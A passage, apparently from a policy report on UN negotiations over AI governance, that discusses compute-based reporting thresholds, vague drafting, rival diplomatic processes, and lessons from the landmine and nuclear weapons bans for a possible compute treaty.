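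Votes have become common, so they are a weaker signal than they used to be. The disarmament committee voted on 49 of its 63 texts in 2025. Sponsors can learn more by counting compute as well as votes. Before tabling a draft, they can list the states likely to support it and add up those states' shares of known computing capacity. If the total is below a quarter, the resolution will have a political effect at best, and its drafters should write it for that purpose.

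If two countries from different regions sponsored the draft, and neither was in open conflict with Washington or Beijing, other governments would find it harder to vote against it just because of who proposed it. The sponsors can also put the reporting form in a separate text, so that other governments can see whether Washington objects to the form itself. Washington may well object, but its allies would find it harder to join in.

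Some resolutions are worth adopting without the main powers, because an American or Chinese government can start using an agreed form later, when it finds that convenient. China, for example, joined the Arms Trade Treaty seven years after its adoption. Such a resolution should avoid language that a later government would have to disown before using the form. Accusing the two countries of digital hegemony in the preamble would make it more awkward for either to fill in the form in 2030.

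### The wording becomes too vague to apply

Vague wording is harder to notice because it pleases all the negotiators. The draft often gets shorter with each revision as they replace numbers with adjectives, remove dates, and qualify commitments with phrases like "as appropriate". Sometimes a narrow definition weakens the text instead. In a 2022 paper on autonomous weapons, China described as unacceptable only those that met all five of its conditions, including that nobody could stop them once launched. An army would be unlikely to want such a weapon, so a ban with that definition would prohibit almost nothing.

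Delegates could test a compute paragraph by asking officials in two ministries whether it requires the company in the earlier example, whose training run came to 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, to do anything. Two versions of such a paragraph follow.

1. States are encouraged to enhance transparency regarding significant computing resources for advanced AI, as appropriate.
2. States are invited to report each year the number of civilian training runs above 10²⁶ operations that took place in their territory.

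Neither version creates a legal duty. Under the first, an official could answer yes, no or "we have published a strategy". Under the second, the run is covered, so a state that omits it has filed a false report. If the negotiators must concede something, they should give up legal force first and keep the number, the date and the verb. They can make a precise voluntary rule binding later, but they would have to renegotiate a vague one.

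Vague wording is sometimes worth accepting. The 2023 compromise on autonomous weapons kept the talks going and gave experts time to work on a draft. But a vague text should at least name a person or body that must produce something more exact by a fixed date. For example, an otherwise vague paragraph can include the sentence "The co-chairs shall circulate a counting method by September 2027."

### Another process competes

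The Center on International Cooperation sees AI governance moving on three tracks: coalitions of like-minded states, the US–China arrangement on incidents, and the UN's universal processes, where the other two might eventually meet. These tracks may also compete for diplomats' time. In September 2026 the Irish prime minister endorsed a joint declaration calling for greater oversight of advanced AI models, according to NewsIreland.EU's *Taoiseach demands AI in human hands* (2026). Two months later Ireland delivered the EU's objections to the Russian draft. Both positions are reasonable, but a small foreign ministry has to follow both tracks with the same one or two people.

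Signs of a competing process can appear months before it does any harm. Two bodies may have reporting dates close together, or a sponsor may insist that its proposal "does not duplicate" existing work before anyone has asked. Russia gave that assurance about its draft. A government may also send senior experts to one meeting and a junior diplomat to the other, as the United States did with the first Dialogue.

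The UN has dealt with rival processes before, on cybersecurity. In 2018 the General Assembly adopted two competing resolutions, a Russian one that created a working group open to all states and an American one that created a group of 25 governmental experts. Many delegations voted for both. The groups met in parallel, and many people expected contradictory results. In 2021 both groups adopted reports by consensus, endorsing the same earlier set of norms for state behaviour. Later talks continued in a single open group. The split had taken extra time and money, but because both groups started from norms that governments had already accepted, neither could easily write separate rules.

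For compute, the bodies would start by using the same method of counting FLOP and the same fields on the form. A resolution could also ask each body to send its figures to the same place by the same date. Both steps are easier than getting governments to give up a forum they control.

### Treaties made without the main powers

When consensus fails, campaigners usually suggest bypassing the states that block it. Two weapons bans came about this way, with very different results.

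In May 1996, the parties to the convention that now hosts the talks on autonomous weapons failed to agree on a landmine ban and only tightened some restrictions on mines. That October, Canada invited governments that wanted a complete ban to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign one. Only states that supported the aim took full part in the negotiations, which allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and dropped out when it did not get them. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty. It entered into force in March 1999, 29 months after Canada's invitation, faster than any of the three UN treaties discussed at the start.

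The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined the treaty. Even so, its members destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines, and the legal trade in them nearly stopped. Some non-members also changed their behaviour. In 2014 the Obama administration limited American use of these mines to the Korean peninsula, but the Trump administration lifted the limit in 2020.

The nuclear weapons ban followed part of the same plan inside the UN. The conference could decide by vote, and in July 2017 it adopted the treaty by 122 votes to 1. The Netherlands, the only NATO member taking part, voted against. More than 70 states have joined and accepted new duties, such as not hosting other countries' weapons. The treaty may also have increased the stigma attached to nuclear arms, but no nuclear power has scrapped a warhead because of it.

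| | Landmine ban | Nuclear weapons ban | Compute treaty without the United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the members had to give up | Over 50 million mines | No nuclear weapons | Limits on about 10% of known compute |
| Effect on states outside | Almost no legal trade, and less use by some | Stigma, but no disarmament | Depends on whether their companies need the members' markets |
| Main weakness | Members can leave when they feel threatened | The possessors ignore it | The largest training runs continue |

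The landmine ban worked as well as it did because its members owned much of what they were banning. Mines were cheap, and dozens of armies had them. Large training runs are more like nuclear weapons, which few countries have. Few notable models come from outside the United States and China, and probably very few of those used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A strict threshold adopted without the two main powers would therefore follow the nuclear precedent. Many states could ratify it while giving up almost nothing, and the companies that worry its supporters would continue as before.

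The Netherlands, South Korea and Japan are unlikely to enforce a compute rule by jointly refusing to sell to anyone who breaks it. In theory they could, since the Netherlands has ASML, South Korea makes memory chips, and Japan supplies important materials and machines. But such a boycott would hit American companies first, and all three countries depend on the United States for their defence. American export law also already reaches many products that contain American technology.

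Countries that buy AI have better prospects of influencing developers outside the treaty. A treaty could require its members to keep a model out of their markets unless its developer has filed the common reporting form. The EU already applies its AI law to foreign companies that sell there, wherever they train their models. If India, Brazil and some other large markets joined the EU in such a treaty, most American and Chinese developers would probably find it cheaper to file the form than to lose the business. This would be closer to the landmine precedent, where members could affect outsiders by closing off trade.

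This requirement would produce reports on models that companies want to sell, but it would not stop a training run or reveal a model that its developer keeps for internal use. The United States could also retaliate. It had no need to do so over landmines, because landmine exports never mattered much to the American economy. Governments have already put off a carbon price on shipping under American pressure, and many would hesitate to risk a trade dispute over a reporting requirement. Members would need to agree in advance to enforce it together, so that the United States can't pressure them into dropping it one at a time.

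Members may also leave. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland withdrew from the landmine ban in 2025 and 2026 because they feared a Russian attack. A state might leave a compute treaty once it has a data centre large enough for the rules to apply. The landmine ban requires six months' notice, which is long enough to finish two 90-day training runs. A compute treaty could keep that notice period but specify that any run begun before the withdrawal takes effect must still be reported until the developer has filed the final total.
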